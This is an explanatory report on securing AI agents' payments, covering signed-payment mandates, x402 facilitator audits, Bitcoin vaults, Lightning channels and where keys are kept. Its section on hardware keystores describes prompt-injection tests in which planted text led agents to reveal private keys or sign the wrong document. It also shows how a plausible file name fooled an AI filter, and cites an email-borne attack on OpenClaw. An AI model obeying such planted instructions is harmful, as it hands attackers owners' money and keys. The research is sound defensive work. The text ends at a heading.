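In tests with USDC's code, the lock rejected all 10,800 attempts with an altered term. Of 1,200 unaltered attempts, it accepted the 233 that came from a permitted sender at a permitted time.

These assumptions affect the research firm in two ways. First, its money is in a smart account, which the proof does not cover because the account's program decides which signatures are valid. An ordinary account whose key the agent and the co-signer share through threshold signing would fit the assumptions better. Second, the trusted signer cannot be the agent, because a compromised agent could compute a valid nonce for terms the owner never saw. The co-signer could be the trusted signer instead. For AP2 purchases, You and colleagues suggest the credential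 provider.

A payment with MandateLock uses 98,084 gas, about 25% more than a payee-only payment without it. At Base's prices in November 2026, a settlement cost $0.00090 with the lock and $0.00072 as an ordinary x402 payment. The facilitator pays the difference, which is tiny for a $40 dataset. For the median x402 payment of about half a cent, the lock raises the fee from 13% to 16% of the price.

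The Commerce Payments Protocol is already in use and prevents the same nine violations, but it needs 151,358 gas. It can also hold money in escrow and refund it, so You et al. recommend it for purchases that might need a refund.

### Why the wallet shows a contract instead of the merchant

With MandateLock, the payee in the signed payment is the lock. You et al. requested signatures in version 13.33.0 of the MetaMask wallet to see what a user would read. The screen showed the merchant's address for a direct payment and the lock's address for a payment through the lock. When they changed the order, only the nonce on the screen changed, and a person can't read the order from a nonce.

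This follows from the token's rules, which let only the signed payee submit a payee-only payment. A merchant with an ordinary account has no program to submit one during the facilitator's transaction. If the signature named the facilitator's account as payee, the facilitator would receive the money. The payee therefore has to be a separate contract that forwards the money to the merchant. A merchant can avoid the problem by running its own receiving contract, whose address then appears on the screen.

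For the research firm, this weakens the co-signer's list of approved payees. If the firm adds the lock to the list, a co-signer that checks only the payee field will approve payments to any merchant that uses the lock. The co-signer has to get the full terms, check the merchant in them and recompute the nonce before it signs. A wallet could do the same and display the merchant's name.

### Computing everything a signed object permits

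MandateLock handles one kind of payment, but an agent may ask a wallet to sign many others. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* therefore defines the "authority closure" of a signed object as every sequence of transfers a holder could cause with it. The object is acceptable only if the mandate allows all these sequences.

There are too many sequences to list, so the researchers' checker, Closure, summarizes them by working out the blockchain, the token, the possible recipients, the largest possible total, and the earliest and latest times money could move. It accepts the object if all of these lie within the mandate. If the object depends on a contract that Closure does not know, it assumes the worst case.

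One test object was a permit for 285.09 USDC, exactly the mandate's cap. It named the approved payee, and its deadline fell before the mandate's. A simulation did not flag it, because signing a permit moves no money. But a permit's deadline applies only to activating the allowance, and the allowance itself never expires. The test program activated the allowance immediately and, 30 days after the mandate ended, moved the money to an attacker's address.

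You et al. prove that to comply with a mandate, any signed object that can move money must have fixed payees, a cap and an end date, just as a delegation must. Ordinary approvals and ERC-2612 permits fail this test whatever values the agent fills in, unless the spender is a contract such as Permit2 that needs a further signature before it moves anything. A co-signer can refuse all approvals and permits without such a spender outright.

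The study also shows that a facilitator's approval is weak evidence that a payment follows the owner's mandate, because the facilitator compares the payment with the merchant's terms and never sees the mandate. Of the 780 faulty objects to which its checks applied, the facilitator accepted 120 when the terms matched the mandate and 690 when a dishonest merchant had written the terms to match the faulty object.

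Closure rejected all 1,680 faulty objects and accepted all 450 correct ones, with a median decision time of at most 12 microseconds. The researchers generated these objects, so the result does not show how often real agents request faulty signatures. They also wrote the checker and most of the attacks, so they had a program compose other attacks as a partly independent test. The program found violations in 49 of 56 faulty objects and in none that Closure had accepted.

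Closure leaves part of the authority gap open because its mandates include neither the order nor the submitter. It accepts a correct x402 payment even though an outsider could submit it first. A co-signer that uses Closure still needs a committed nonce or a contract such as MandateLock to cover the order and the submitter.

### What two audits of x402 found

Software that doesn't follow the rules can cause losses even when the signature is valid. Li and colleagues examined three kits for adding x402 to a service: Coinbase's TypeScript kit and third-party kits in Python and Rust. They checked for six protections, tested four live services on a test network, and found 11 vulnerabilities.

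All three kits rejected payments outside their validity period. None tied a payment to the item it was for, and none instructed intermediate servers not to store paid pages, which can let later visitors read them for free. The Python kit could deliver an item before settlement and ignore a later settlement failure. In one test, researchers sent a live service 1,000 copies of a single payment at once. The token contract protected the buyer's money, but the service delivered 248 responses and received one payment.

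Wang and colleagues tested 15 gateways, called facilitators, that handled 99% of observed x402 transactions. They derived eight rules from the protocol and its payment formats. For example, a facilitator should check a payment again just before submitting it and report success only after the payment has settled on the blockchain. Their tool sent valid and altered payments to each facilitator and compared the responses with the blockchain's records, so it did not need the facilitators' code.

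Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the tool found 49 violations in total. From these the researchers identified 31 vulnerabilities:

| Possible harm | Facilitators affected |
|---|---|
| Disrupted service, mainly through wasted transaction fees | 15 |
| Goods delivered without payment | 12 |
| Expensive transactions at the facilitator's cost | 3 |
| Theft of the facilitator's own assets | 1 |

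The total includes cases the researchers did not fully carry out, to avoid overloading working services or taking goods from other merchants. They confirmed two of the 12 cases of unpaid goods from start to finish. In both, the facilitator approved a payment without a new transfer on the blockchain.

Most of these faults cost merchants and facilitators money, and none let a facilitator change the payee or amount in a signed payment. The study focused on faulty facilitators rather than dishonest ones, but Wang and colleagues note that a dishonest one could still misreport a payment's status, reject a valid payment or delay it.

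Published work describes only partial fixes. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to 14 of the 15 operators; the other had no practical channel for security reports. By 6 February 2026, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some. Li and colleagues reported three issues to Coinbase but mention no fix. For payments on the Solana blockchain, Ling and colleagues describe a partial fix that stores recent payments for 120 seconds to catch duplicates. x402's design leaves the choice of submitter open, and the sample from Base shows that this was still the norm in November 2026.

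### Submission and delivery

A signed payment gives permission to move money but does not oblige anyone to do so. The definition of the authority gap therefore treats as allowed any history in which no money moves. A gateway that drops the firm's $40 payment stays within the mandate, even if the agent misses a deadline as a result.

Naming a single facilitator in the signature makes this problem worse. If a facilitator drops an ordinary x402 payment, the merchant can take the payment to another facilitator. With MandateLock, the merchant would need a new signature unless the terms allow any submitter. But if they do, an outsider could again submit first. Few merchants have an alternative ready anyway, since Wang and colleagues found that 93% of the merchant servers they observed used only one facilitator.

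The agent's software should not rely on the gateway to find out whether a payment went through. It can look up the payment's nonce on the blockchain through a separate connection. This helps even when the gateway is honest because, as Ling and colleagues point out, a facilitator may report a failure while the transaction is still pending.

A signature also can't make the merchant deliver. Escrow allows a refund, but somebody still has to judge whether the delivered data was good enough. You et al. also mention A402, a proposed protocol that uses trusted hardware to tie a payment to the service's execution. That could help when an agent buys a computation, but a program can run correctly and still return useless market data. For purchases of a cent or less, a dispute would cost more than the refund, so the agent may do better to buy one page first and stop if it is worthless.

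## Delayed payments, cancellation keys and payment channels

The research firm's agent has to pay for market data within seconds, but the firm can wait a day when it moves the $5,000 to a new account. Waiting makes a veto by cancellation possible, where a payment goes through after a delay unless the holder of a cancellation key stops it. The co-signer has a veto by refusal instead, so a payment fails unless the co-signer signs it.

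A delayed withdrawal has two steps. Someone with the everyday key announces it on the blockchain, and nobody can complete it until a fixed time has passed, such as 24 hours. During that time, someone with the cancellation key can send the money, but only to a recovery address the firm chose beforehand. A smart account's program can enforce these rules directly. Bitcoin has no such accounts, so designers build each step as a separate transaction and call the result a vault.

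### A Bitcoin vault, transaction by transaction

A Bitcoin transaction locks money with a script, a short program that sets the conditions for spending it. Most scripts only ask for signatures. A covenant is a script that also restricts the next transaction, for example by requiring it to carry a certain script of its own. Bartoletti, Lande and Zunino (2020), in *Bitcoin covenants unchained*, use covenants to build a vault for an owner with an everyday key and a recovery key:

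1. **Deposit.** The owner locks one bitcoin in the vault. The everyday key can spend it, but only through a transaction that carries the waiting script.
2. **Withdrawal.** The owner signs such a transaction and names a recipient. The delay starts when the transaction reaches the blockchain.
3. **Completion.** After the delay, the recipient can take the money.
4. **Cancellation.** Before the delay ends, the owner can cancel the withdrawal by spending the money with the recovery key.

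A thief who steals only the everyday key can start a withdrawal but has to wait, which gives the owner time to cancel. In this version, however, the recovery key can send the waiting money anywhere, so a thief with both keys can start a withdrawal and take the money immediately.

Bartoletti et al. fix this with a recursive vault, in which the recovery key can only return the money to the vault. The script records whether the money is at rest or waiting. The everyday key moves it from rest to waiting, the recovery key moves it back, and both transactions must carry the same script. The money can leave the vault only after the full delay. If a thief with both keys starts a withdrawal, the owner can return the money to the vault, and can do so as often as the thief tries.

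This keeps the thief from taking the money, but the owner has to catch every attempt. The thief can also use the recovery key to cancel the owner's withdrawals, so neither can get the money out. The published scripts also restrict the next transaction's script but not the amount it passes on. A working vault must fix the amount too, because otherwise a thief could leave a cent waiting and send the rest elsewhere at once.

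### Pre-signed vaults and watchtowers

Bitcoin did not support covenants when Bartoletti and colleagues wrote. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* describes a way to achieve a similar effect without changing Bitcoin's rules. The owner creates a temporary key, deposits money at its address, signs two transactions in advance and then deletes the key so that nobody can sign a different transaction for the deposit. One transaction starts a withdrawal, after which the everyday wallet can spend the money only after a delay. The other sends the money to a recovery wallet during that delay.

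The delay is secure only if every copy of the temporary key is deleted, because anyone who still had one could bypass it. Once the key is deleted, nobody can ever spend a later payment to the same address.

A watchtower is a service that monitors the blockchain for withdrawals the owner did not order, and either warns the owner or responds by itself. In this design, it consists of several computers that each follow the Bitcoin network and can store the transaction that sends money to the recovery wallet. They need no key that controls the money, so a thief who broke into one could inconvenience the owner by moving the money to the recovery wallet, but could not steal it.

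A thief who has the everyday key can still get around the watchtower by waiting until the owner starts a genuine withdrawal, then taking the money when the delay ends. The watchtower raises no alarm because the owner did order the withdrawal. The protocol therefore spreads the money over many vaults and opens them at a limited rate. If the firm kept its $5,000 in ten equal vaults and opened one at a time, this thief could take $500 before the firm noticed.

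### Whether the cancellation arrives in time

Let D be the delay, n the time the firm needs to notice a withdrawal, d the time it needs to decide, and r the time it takes to get the cancellation recorded on the blockchain. The veto works only if

n + d + r < D.

Suppose the delay is 24 hours. The firm notices the withdrawal after 6 hours, spends 8 hours deciding whether a colleague ordered it, and needs 1 hour to record the cancellation. That makes 15 hours, so the cancellation succeeds with 9 hours to spare.

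Now suppose the firm checks its account only through the gateway, and the gateway hides the withdrawal for another 12 hours by reporting an old balance. The firm then needs 27 hours in total, so the thief completes the withdrawal three hours before the cancellation is ready. The gateway can do this without a key or a forged signature. It could also show the withdrawal promptly and then drop the cancellation.

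Alerts and cancellations therefore need a route that does not pass through the gateway. The firm could run its own computer on the blockchain's network or use watchtowers that do not depend on the gateway, and it should have a second way to submit transactions. Adding watchtowers helps because one honest watchtower is enough to alert the firm.

The delay also has to cover the hours when nobody at the firm is working. If a thief announces a withdrawal at 9 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the firm takes 60 hours to notice. With 8 hours to decide and 1 to record, the delay would have to be longer than 69 hours. Alternatively, a watchtower could automatically cancel every withdrawal that is not on a list of planned ones, which would reduce noticing and deciding to minutes. The agent must not be able to edit that list. A mistake in it would send money to the recovery address,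 and somebody would have to get the recovery key out of the safe.

Recording can also take longer when the blockchain is busy, and a thief can choose such a moment. A cancellation signed months earlier may carry too low a fee to get through quickly. In *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults*, the everyday wallet adds the fee when somebody publishes a pre-signed transaction. The firm must ensure that a thief who controls this wallet cannot stop the fee from being added.

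### Choosing between refusal and cancellation

| | Veto by refusal | Veto by cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of an honest payment | As fast as the key holder signs | Always the full delay |
| Key holder stays silent | Payment fails | Payment goes through |
| Key holder loses the key | Money freezes unless there is another path | Payments continue without protection |
| Key holder is dishonest | Can block every payment | Can send every withdrawal to the recovery address |
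| What a thief has to do | Get the key holder's signature | Keep the key holder from acting in time |

Swambo (2022), in *Evolving Bitcoin Custody*, argues that a withdrawal delay lets owners choose how to balance security against quick access, and that ordinary multisignature does not offer this choice. The thesis presents Ajolote, a custody system in which either the owner or an automated watchtower can reject a withdrawal during the delay. A longer delay gives them more time to react but makes the owner wait longer for every legitimate withdrawal.

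It makes sense for the research firm to use refusal for the agent's purchases and cancellation for the delayed recovery path. A recovery then goes ahead unless it is cancelled, so a co-signer that has gone out of business cannot block it by staying silent.

### How a payment channel makes small payments fast

An agent buying pages at half a cent each cannot wait 24 hours for every one. A payment channel avoids this by applying the delay once, at the end of a long series of payments.

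Suppose the firm and a data seller lock $100 of the firm's bitcoin in a transaction that they can spend only together. They first sign a closing transaction that would return the $100 to the firm, so the money can't get stuck. For each purchase, they sign a new closing transaction that divides the money differently, such as $60 for the firm and $40 for the seller. They keep these transactions private, but either can publish the latest one at any time. Thousands of payments then need only two transactions on the blockchain, one to open the channel and one to close it.

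The old closing transactions still carry valid signatures, so the firm might publish the one that gives it the full $100. In *Bitcoin Payment-Channels for Resource Limited IoT Devices*, Hannon and Jin (2018) explain the penalty that discourages this. Whoever publishes a closing transaction must wait a set number of blocks before spending their own share. Each time the two sides agree on a new division, they exchange secrets that cancel the old one. If the firm publishes the old $100 division, the seller can use the firm's secret to take the entire $100 during the wait.

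The penalty is a veto by cancellation, so the same timing condition applies. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so a wait of 144 blocks gives the seller about a day to respond. The seller's software can tell immediately that the published balance is old, but somebody still has to be watching for it.

The Lightning Network links many such channels, so the firm can pay a seller with whom it has no channel of its own. The seller picks a secret and gives the firm a hash of it. Each recipient along the route must reveal the secret before a deadline to collect its payment, or the money returns to the sender. An intermediary learns the secret when it pays the next node, and uses it to collect from the previous one. It can refuse to forward a payment, but then it cannot collect the money.

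### LNGate: a weak device behind an untrusted gateway

*LNGate2* (Kurt, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for small devices, such as a car's toll unit, to make Lightning payments without running a Lightning node and a full Bitcoin node, which together took more than 473 gigabytes of storage at the time. A gateway runs both nodes and charges a fee for each payment the device sends, while the device only helps to sign. An AI agent that pays through somebody else's Lightning node is in a similar position.

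The channel runs from the gateway to another Lightning node, called the bridge. The device and the gateway share the key for their end through two-party threshold signing. To open a channel:

1. The device chooses a bridge and an amount, and asks the gateway to open the channel.
2. The device and the gateway jointly create a key, of which each holds one share.
3. The gateway drafts a transaction that moves the device's bitcoin to an address controlled by this joint key and the bridge's key.
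4. The device and the gateway jointly derive the value behind the first cancellation secret, so that neither can reveal the secret alone.
5. They jointly sign the bridge's copy of the opening balance, and the bridge signs theirs.
6. The gateway publishes the funding transaction and waits, usually for three confirmations.

To make a payment, the device sends the gateway an amount and a destination. The gateway deducts its fee and adds the pending payment to the channel's balance. The device and the gateway jointly sign the new balance, and each end then cancels the previous one. When the recipient reveals the payment's secret, a second round of signatures makes the payment final. Receiving works similarly, so the device must be online for that too.

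Kurt and colleagues also give the device a separate share in every closing transaction. In their example, the device opens a channel with 10 bitcoin and sends 1 bitcoin. The gateway takes a deliberately exaggerated fee of 0.1 from that payment. The closing transaction then pays 9 to the device and 0.1 to the gateway, with 0.9 pending for the recipient. The device's share has no waiting period and no penalty. If the gateway publishes an old balance, the bridge can confiscate the gateway's share but not the device's.

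The gateway therefore cannot spend the device's money alone or sign a new balance without the device. It can still stop cooperating, for example by refusing to close the channel unless the device pays a ransom. Kurt and colleagues argue that the device should refuse and wait, because the gateway gains nothing from a deadlock and loses its fees. The loss of fees is weak protection for a device with $70 in the channel if those fees are only a few cents. The bridge could end the deadlock by publishing its latest balance, which would pay the device its share. But in the protocol the device sends its closing request to the gateway, so it would need another way to reach the bridge.

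### How long the joint signing takes

Kurt and colleagues tested the protocol on Bitcoin's test network with a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, as the device and a desktop computer as the gateway. These are averages over 30 runs, without the time for blockchain confirmations:

| Operation | Gateway alone | With the device, over WiFi | With the device, over Bluetooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a channel | 0.32 s | 1.73 s | 2.85 s |
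| Send a payment | 0.33 s | 1.01 s | 2.97 s |
| Receive a payment | 0.30 s | 1.08 s | 2.93 s |
| Close a channel | 0.18 s | 0.91 s | 1.35 s |

Over WiFi, most of the extra time comes from computing the joint signatures. One signature took 166 milliseconds when both halves of the computation ran on the Raspberry Pi, and a payment in the test needed four. Even the Bluetooth version is fast enough for an agent that pays once every five seconds. Payments sent in bursts take longer: when one device sent 100 at once, the average delay was 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for an ordinary node. When five devices did this through the same gateway, the average rose to 7.18 seconds.

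The full protocol may be somewhat slower than these figures suggest. Kurt and colleagues report that their prototype shares the key that controls the channel's money, but do not say whether it also shares the cancellation secrets.

### When the gateway and the bridge work together

If the device only sends money, its share shrinks and the bridge's share grows with every payment, so no old balance is worth more to the bridge than the current one. Once the device receives money, even a refund, an old balance can be worth more to the bridge.

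Suppose the device has $20 in the channel and the bridge has $80. The device receives $50, so it now has $70 and the bridge has $30. The bridge then publishes the old balance, which carries valid signatures from when it was current. The device cannot see the blockchain, and the gateway, which should respond, pretends to be offline. The bridge ends up with $80, and the device loses $50 without signing anything new.

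Kurt and colleagues use game theory to argue that the gateway and the bridge will not collude. If the bridge publishes an old balance, the gateway can take the bridge's entire $80 as a penalty. A gateway that wants as much money as possible will take it all, even if it promised to share. The bridge expects this, so it closes the channel honestly.

The argument assumes that the gateway and the bridge cannot make a binding deal. A written contract, an advance payment or a wish to repeat the fraud with other devices could make them cooperate. Kurt and colleagues acknowledge that the device can lose money if one party controls both nodes. They propose letting the device choose the bridge, but one company can run many nodes under different names. The penalty does not compensate the device either. In their model, the gateway keeps the $80 and the device is left with the $20 from the old balance.

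An agent that only buys things can avoid the problem by using a channel only for outgoing payments and taking refunds elsewhere. A device that also receives money needs someone else to watch the blockchain. Hannon and Jin propose two pools of outsiders for devices that have a channel directly with their gateway. Members of one pool publish the device's transactions, and members of the other alert it when the gateway publishes an old balance. Any one member can do its pool's job and earn a fee for it.

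The gateway would have to bribe the whole pool. If an alert earns a watcher $1, each watcher should want at least $1 to keep quiet. If the gateway could gain $50 from an old balance, bribing more than 50 watchers would be unprofitable. Hannon and Jin therefore base the pool's size on the fees and the money in the channel. Their protection fails if the gateway secretly runs all the watchers.

### Iceberg: several signers at one end of a channel

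In LNGate, both the gateway and the bridge need modified Lightning software. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (Gerhart, Kohen and colleagues, August 2026) presents Iceberg, which lets several signers control one end of a channel. The partner at the other end runs its usual software and sees what looks like a single signer.

With four signers, for example, Iceberg's secret key is the sum of four numbers. Each signer holds three of them and lacks a different one, so a single corrupt signer never has all four, but any two signers together do.

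Signing is harder than splitting the key. Each signature uses a secret one-time number, and Lightning requires each end of a channel to commit to its number before the transaction exists. A signer who was online for that step may be offline when the transaction arrives, so any group large enough to sign must be able to produce the same number. In Iceberg, the signers compute this number from their long-term secrets and the serial number of the channel's current balance.

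This creates a danger if the signers ever sign two different transactions under one serial number. In simplified form, a signature is s = r + c·x, where x is the secret key, r is the one-time number, and anyone can compute c from the transaction. If x = 3 and r = 4, a transaction with c = 2 gives s = 10 and one with c = 5 gives s = 19. An observer can subtract and divide, (19 − 10)/(5 − 2) = 3, and has the key. Signing an old balance would also be costly, because the partner could claim the penalty. The signers must therefore agree on the current balance before they sign, which requires a larger group:

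| Corrupt signers tolerated | Signers who could together rebuild the key | Signers needed to make a payment | Smallest group | Payments per second on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary single key) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13.4 |

A group of four needs three signers for an honest payment, but a thief needs only two, because any two signers can rebuild the key outside the protocol and so form a qualified set. Gerhart and colleagues prove that nobody can forge the group's signature with fewer than two corrupt signers, provided the honest signers never sign two messages under the same serial number.

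The Iceberg prototype is built into eclair, a Lightning program in everyday use. The speeds in the table were measured on one machine and leave out network delay between the signers. Each payment needs eight rounds of messages within the group, so a round-trip time of 50 milliseconds would add about 0.4 seconds. The prototype also does not yet let the group close a channel, either by agreement or in a dispute. Closing is how the owner gets the money back, so the prototype is not ready for real money until that works.

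### Buying a secret through intermediaries

Channels and vaults control where the money goes, but the buyer may still receive nothing for it. Taylor, Gerhart and Thyagarajan address this problem in *How To Make Delegated Payments on Bitcoin* (2026) for buyers who delegate the purchase to intermediaries, which the paper calls proxies. They point out that protocols such as AP2 standardize how an agent authorizes a payment but do not ensure that the buyer gets the goods if and only if the seller gets paid.

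The design builds on adaptor signatures, which suit the sale of a secret, such as the key to an encrypted dataset. The buyer's side gives the seller an incomplete signature on the payment. The seller can complete it only by using the secret, and has to publish the completed signature to collect the money. Anyone who has both versions can then compute the secret from the difference between them. In simplified form, if the incomplete signature is 12 and the completed one is 17, the secret is 5.

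An ordinary intermediary that handled the incomplete signature would also learn the secret, and could resell the dataset. In Taylor and colleagues' version, only the buyer can recover the secret. The buyer sends a single request and does not have to manage any long-term keys, and the proxies complete the exchange with the seller. If the buyer can recover the secret, the seller is sure of payment.

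These guarantees hold as long as fewer than a threshold number of proxies collude. If too few proxies cooperate, the purchase still cannot go through, as in any threshold arrangement. The prototype supports up to 30 proxies. The buyer's and seller's computations take microseconds, the proxies' take milliseconds, and the blockchain fee is the same as for an ordinary payment.

The exchange guarantees only that the buyer gets the agreed secret, not that the data it unlocks is any good.

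## Where the keys are kept

The agent's key for the research firm's account sits on the agent's own server, so anyone who breaks into the server can copy it. The firm could instead move the key to a separate signer, which signs payments at the agent's request and never hands over the key. The key would then be much harder to steal, but a thief who controls the agent could still ask for signatures.

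A thief who steals a key can sign anything from any computer until the firm removes the key from the account or moves the money. A thief who has to send requests to the signer gets only what the signer's rules allow, and loses access when the firm cancels the agent's credential. But if the signer has no rules, the thief can get a $5,000 payment by requesting it. MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) concedes that an enclave is no more secure than giving the agent the signer directly if the agent's environment holds a secret that commands the enclave. The benefit, it says, comes from the rules an enclave can apply.

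### Six places for a key

| Where the key is | Who can read it | Who can ask for a signature | Who can change the rules | Who can block a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own process | Anyone who controls the agent's machine | The same people | The same people | The same people |
| Separate signing service | The service's administrators | Anyone with a valid credential | The service's administrators | The service |
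| Hardware module | Nobody, if the key was created inside and cannot leave | Any software with an open session | Whoever runs the software in front of it | Whoever runs the module |
| Enclave | The code inside | Registered users | The owner's administrators, and whoever releases the code | The company that runs it |
| Shares spread over several parties | Nobody, unless enough holders collude | Anyone whose request passes the policy check | Whoever runs the policy check | Enough holders to prevent a quorum |
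| Custodian | The custodian, unless its own hardware prevents it | The customer's authorized users | The custodian, usually on the customer's instructions | The custodian |

Password vaults and similar software do not close the gap between the first two rows and the third. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) explain in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that such software still loads the raw key into a server's memory when the agent needs it, so anyone who copies that memory can get the key. They cite an attack on the agent framework OpenClaw, in which an attacker planted instructions in an email and obtained private keys in under five minutes.

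Threshold signing, which splits a key into shares, protects better against theft of the key than against tricking the signers into using it. In the custody design that Ethereum IPTF describes, a policy engine checks each request before passing it to the signing nodes. A thief has to break into several nodes to steal the key, but only into the policy engine to get a signature, unless the nodes also check requests themselves. Ethereum IPTF recommends additional offline approvals for large payments. Fireblocks' *Co-signer security checklist* suggests that customers who run an automated co-signer connect it to their own program, which can log every approval request and apply extra checks.

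### What a hardware key prevents by itself

Sambrook and Sovio tested theft and persuasion separately. Their agents had to sign documents, and the researchers planted instructions in the material the agents read. They used three language models that tend to follow such instructions.

In 36 trials, the planted text contained an instruction to reveal a private key. This worked eight times when the key was in an ordinary file. It never worked with a hardware keystore, because there was no key file to read. In another 108 trials, the instruction was to sign the wrong document. This worked 18 times when the key was in the keystore but there were no further checks.

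The researchers therefore built a system with five layers, four of checks and then the keystore itself:

1. **Registration.** Only an agent that the operator has registered can open a session.
2. **Session.** Each conversation gets a token with an expiry time, a maximum number of signatures and the user's exact request, all fixed before the agent reads anything from outside.
3. **Fixed rules.** Software checks whether the agent may use the requested function. If the operator approved a particular document in advance, the software compares its hash with that of the document the agent wants signed.
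4. **AI filter.** A second language model compares the user's request with the proposed action. It sees the file's name and size but not its text. Instructions inside the document therefore cannot reach it directly, but they can influence which file name the agent submits, and the name affects the filter's verdict.
5. **Hardware.** The keystore signs and returns only the signature.

If the operator approved no document in advance, or the agent has fetched outside web content, a person has to approve the signature.

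With all five layers, none of the 144 attacks succeeded, compared with 26 without them. The system also completed all ten legitimate tasks that the models attempted. The fixed rules and the keystore account for this result, because the AI filter was easy to fool. When an attacker replaced "contract.txt" with "appendix_b.txt", the filter alone stopped every attack. When the substitute was named "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the filter blocked none of 60 attempts, and 44 attacks succeeded.

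The tests provide little evidence about how well human approval works. The attack requests that reached this stage failed because nobody answered before the time limit, and the legitimate ones passed because the test program approved them automatically. A real person might accept the plausible file name, as the filter did. The prototype also does not limit how many requests it sends, so a tired approver could start accepting them without reading them.

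Sambrook and Sovio also acknowledge that the audit log has no protection against tampering and that the design assumes nobody has compromised the computer's operating system. They ran the attacks against a software imitation of a hardware module, then measured speed on a physical TPM, a small security chip. When 20 agents used the chip at once, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, nearly all because sessions expired while the agents waited. Even with five agents, the chip produced about one signature every two seconds. Five agents that each pay every five seconds would need twice that rate.

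The agents in the study signed files, but Sambrook and Sovio suggest applying the same idea to payments by fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. The research firm could do this for a $40 dataset with a known price, but not for half-cent pages, because the agent learns the price and payee from each quote and a person would have to approve thousands of purchases a day. Those purchases need general rules, such as the co-signer's list of payees and daily limit.

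### One request through an enclave

An enclave can hold the key and apply the rules in the same protected place. Turnkey, whose signing service Catena uses, describes a request in these steps:

1. The agent's software writes a request with the payment, the customer's account number at Turnkey and the time. It signs the whole request with the agent's own credential, which is not the key that controls the money.
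2. Turnkey's gateway receives the request, and a coordinator passes it from one enclave to the next. Turnkey treats both as untrusted. They can delay or drop a request, but any change would invalidate the agent's signature.
3. The coordinator fetches the customer's list of users and rules from a database. One enclave has signed and dated this record, so a database administrator cannot add a user. Restoring an old version fails once its date is too far in the past.
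4. A second enclave decodes the transaction and signs a summary of what it does.
5. A third enclave, the policy engine, finds the user who signed the request, rejects it if it is more than an hour old, and applies the customer's rules. It then signs a ruling that contains the request and the decision.
6. The signing enclave checks the ruling and the customer's record, decrypts the key, signs the payment named in the ruling and discards the decrypted key.

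The gateway gains nothing by replaying a request for an x402 payment within the hour, because any second signature would cover the same payment, which the token contract accepts only once.

The enclave also enforces badly written rules. Turnkey's *Agentic Wallets*, a guide for customers, gives four sample rules for a trading agent:

- The agent may sign transactions from its own wallet.
- The agent may sign transactions with one particular exchange.
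- The agent and a person together may sign transactions above 0.1 ether.
- The agent may not sign transactions above 0.5 ether.

According to Turnkey's documentation, a request is allowed if at least one permission matches it and no rule forbids it. If a firm installed all four rules, the first would let the agent send up to 0.5 ether to any address without a person's approval, so the second and third would restrict nothing. The cap also applies only to the ether a transaction carries. A USDC transfer normally carries none, because its amount is in the instruction to the token contract. The agent could therefore send all the wallet's USDC at once. A firm can fix the first problem by putting the payee, the amount and the required approvals into a single permission. To limit USDC transfers, it can also give Turnkey a description of the token contract's functions, so that a rule can test the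 amount.

### What attestation shows

The customer cannot look inside Turnkey's enclaves, so they rely on attestation to verify which code the enclaves run. When an enclave starts, a security module records hashes of the enclave's software and signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Amazon. Turnkey builds its software so that the same source code always produces the same binary. According to AWS, anyone can build the enclave's operating system from source and compare the hashes with the signed ones. Turnkey also issues signed proofs of individual decisions, for example that the policy engine allowed a request.

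None of this shows that the owner wanted the payment. If a thief uses the agent to buy useless data from an approved seller, the hashes still match and the proofs are still accurate.

Hawkins (2026), in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents*, distinguishes the owner's consent, which establishes that the spending was wanted, from attestation, which establishes which program may do it. Attestation does not show that the program is free of errors, and it depends on the hardware maker's root key. An attestation proves nothing about the present unless it includes a fresh random number from whoever is checking it.

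### A discontinued IETF draft

Turnkey's attestation covers the signer but not the agent that sends the requests. Hawkins's proposal, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would have covered the agent's payment software too. The owner would sign a statement naming the agent's key, the hash of the approved software, the spending limits and an expiry time. Before settling a payment, the "payment executor", typically a gateway or custodian, would check nine things:

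1. The attestation is genuine and fresh.
2. It belongs to the key named in the statement.
3. That key was created in the protected environment and could never leave it.
4. The running software has the approved hash.
5. The key signed this payment's terms, and the executor has not settled the payment before.
6. The payment is within the limits.
7. The statement has not expired.
8. A public log contains the statement, and its issuer may spend from this account.
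9. No later statement replaces or revokes it.

The third check is stricter than checking whether the key can be exported now, because an earlier export may have left a copy. It relies on a separate draft, *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* by Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), which defines how attestation evidence describes a key's protection.

Hawkins warns that a design can pass all these checks and still fail. If the protected environment's signing interface accepts requests from other software, an unapproved program can obtain a valid signature from the approved key. An owner who distrusts the gateway has a further problem, because the gateway does the checking. The public log shows that the owner issued the statement, but not that the gateway performed the checks for a given payment. The research firm would need its co-signer to perform them.

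The draft was one person's proposal and never became a standard. Hawkins's *Notice of Discontinuation* (2026) replaced its text on 27 August and refers readers to the x402 working groups and to the IETF's SCITT working group, which works on public logs of signed statements.

### How the agent's key can unlock MetaMask's design

MetaMask's server-wallet design separates the agent's key, which signs requests, from the account key, which controls the money. An enclave checks each request against spending limits and a list of permitted contracts, among other rules, and simulates it. If it passes, the enclave signs with the account key. MetaMask chose an enclave for speed, reporting that threshold signing took four to five seconds per signature with five key holders. Lindell's two-party protocol took a small fraction of a second, so the delay depends heavily on the protocol and the number of holders.

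The export function undoes much of the separation. The design encrypts the account key with the agent's key and stores the result in a database outside the enclave. To export the account key, the agent sends a signed request, receives the encrypted copy and decrypts it with its own key. The enclave can apply rules to this request, but a thief with the agent's key and a copy of the database could decrypt the account key without sending a request, then sign payments without any limit.

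Replacing the agent's key after a theft would not help, because the enclave would encrypt the same account key again and the old agent key would still decrypt the thief's copy. The firm would have to move its money to a new account. A safer design would encrypt the stored copy with a key that only the enclave has. MetaMask published this as a reference design while still developing the product, so a finished version may differ.

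### Other ways around the rules

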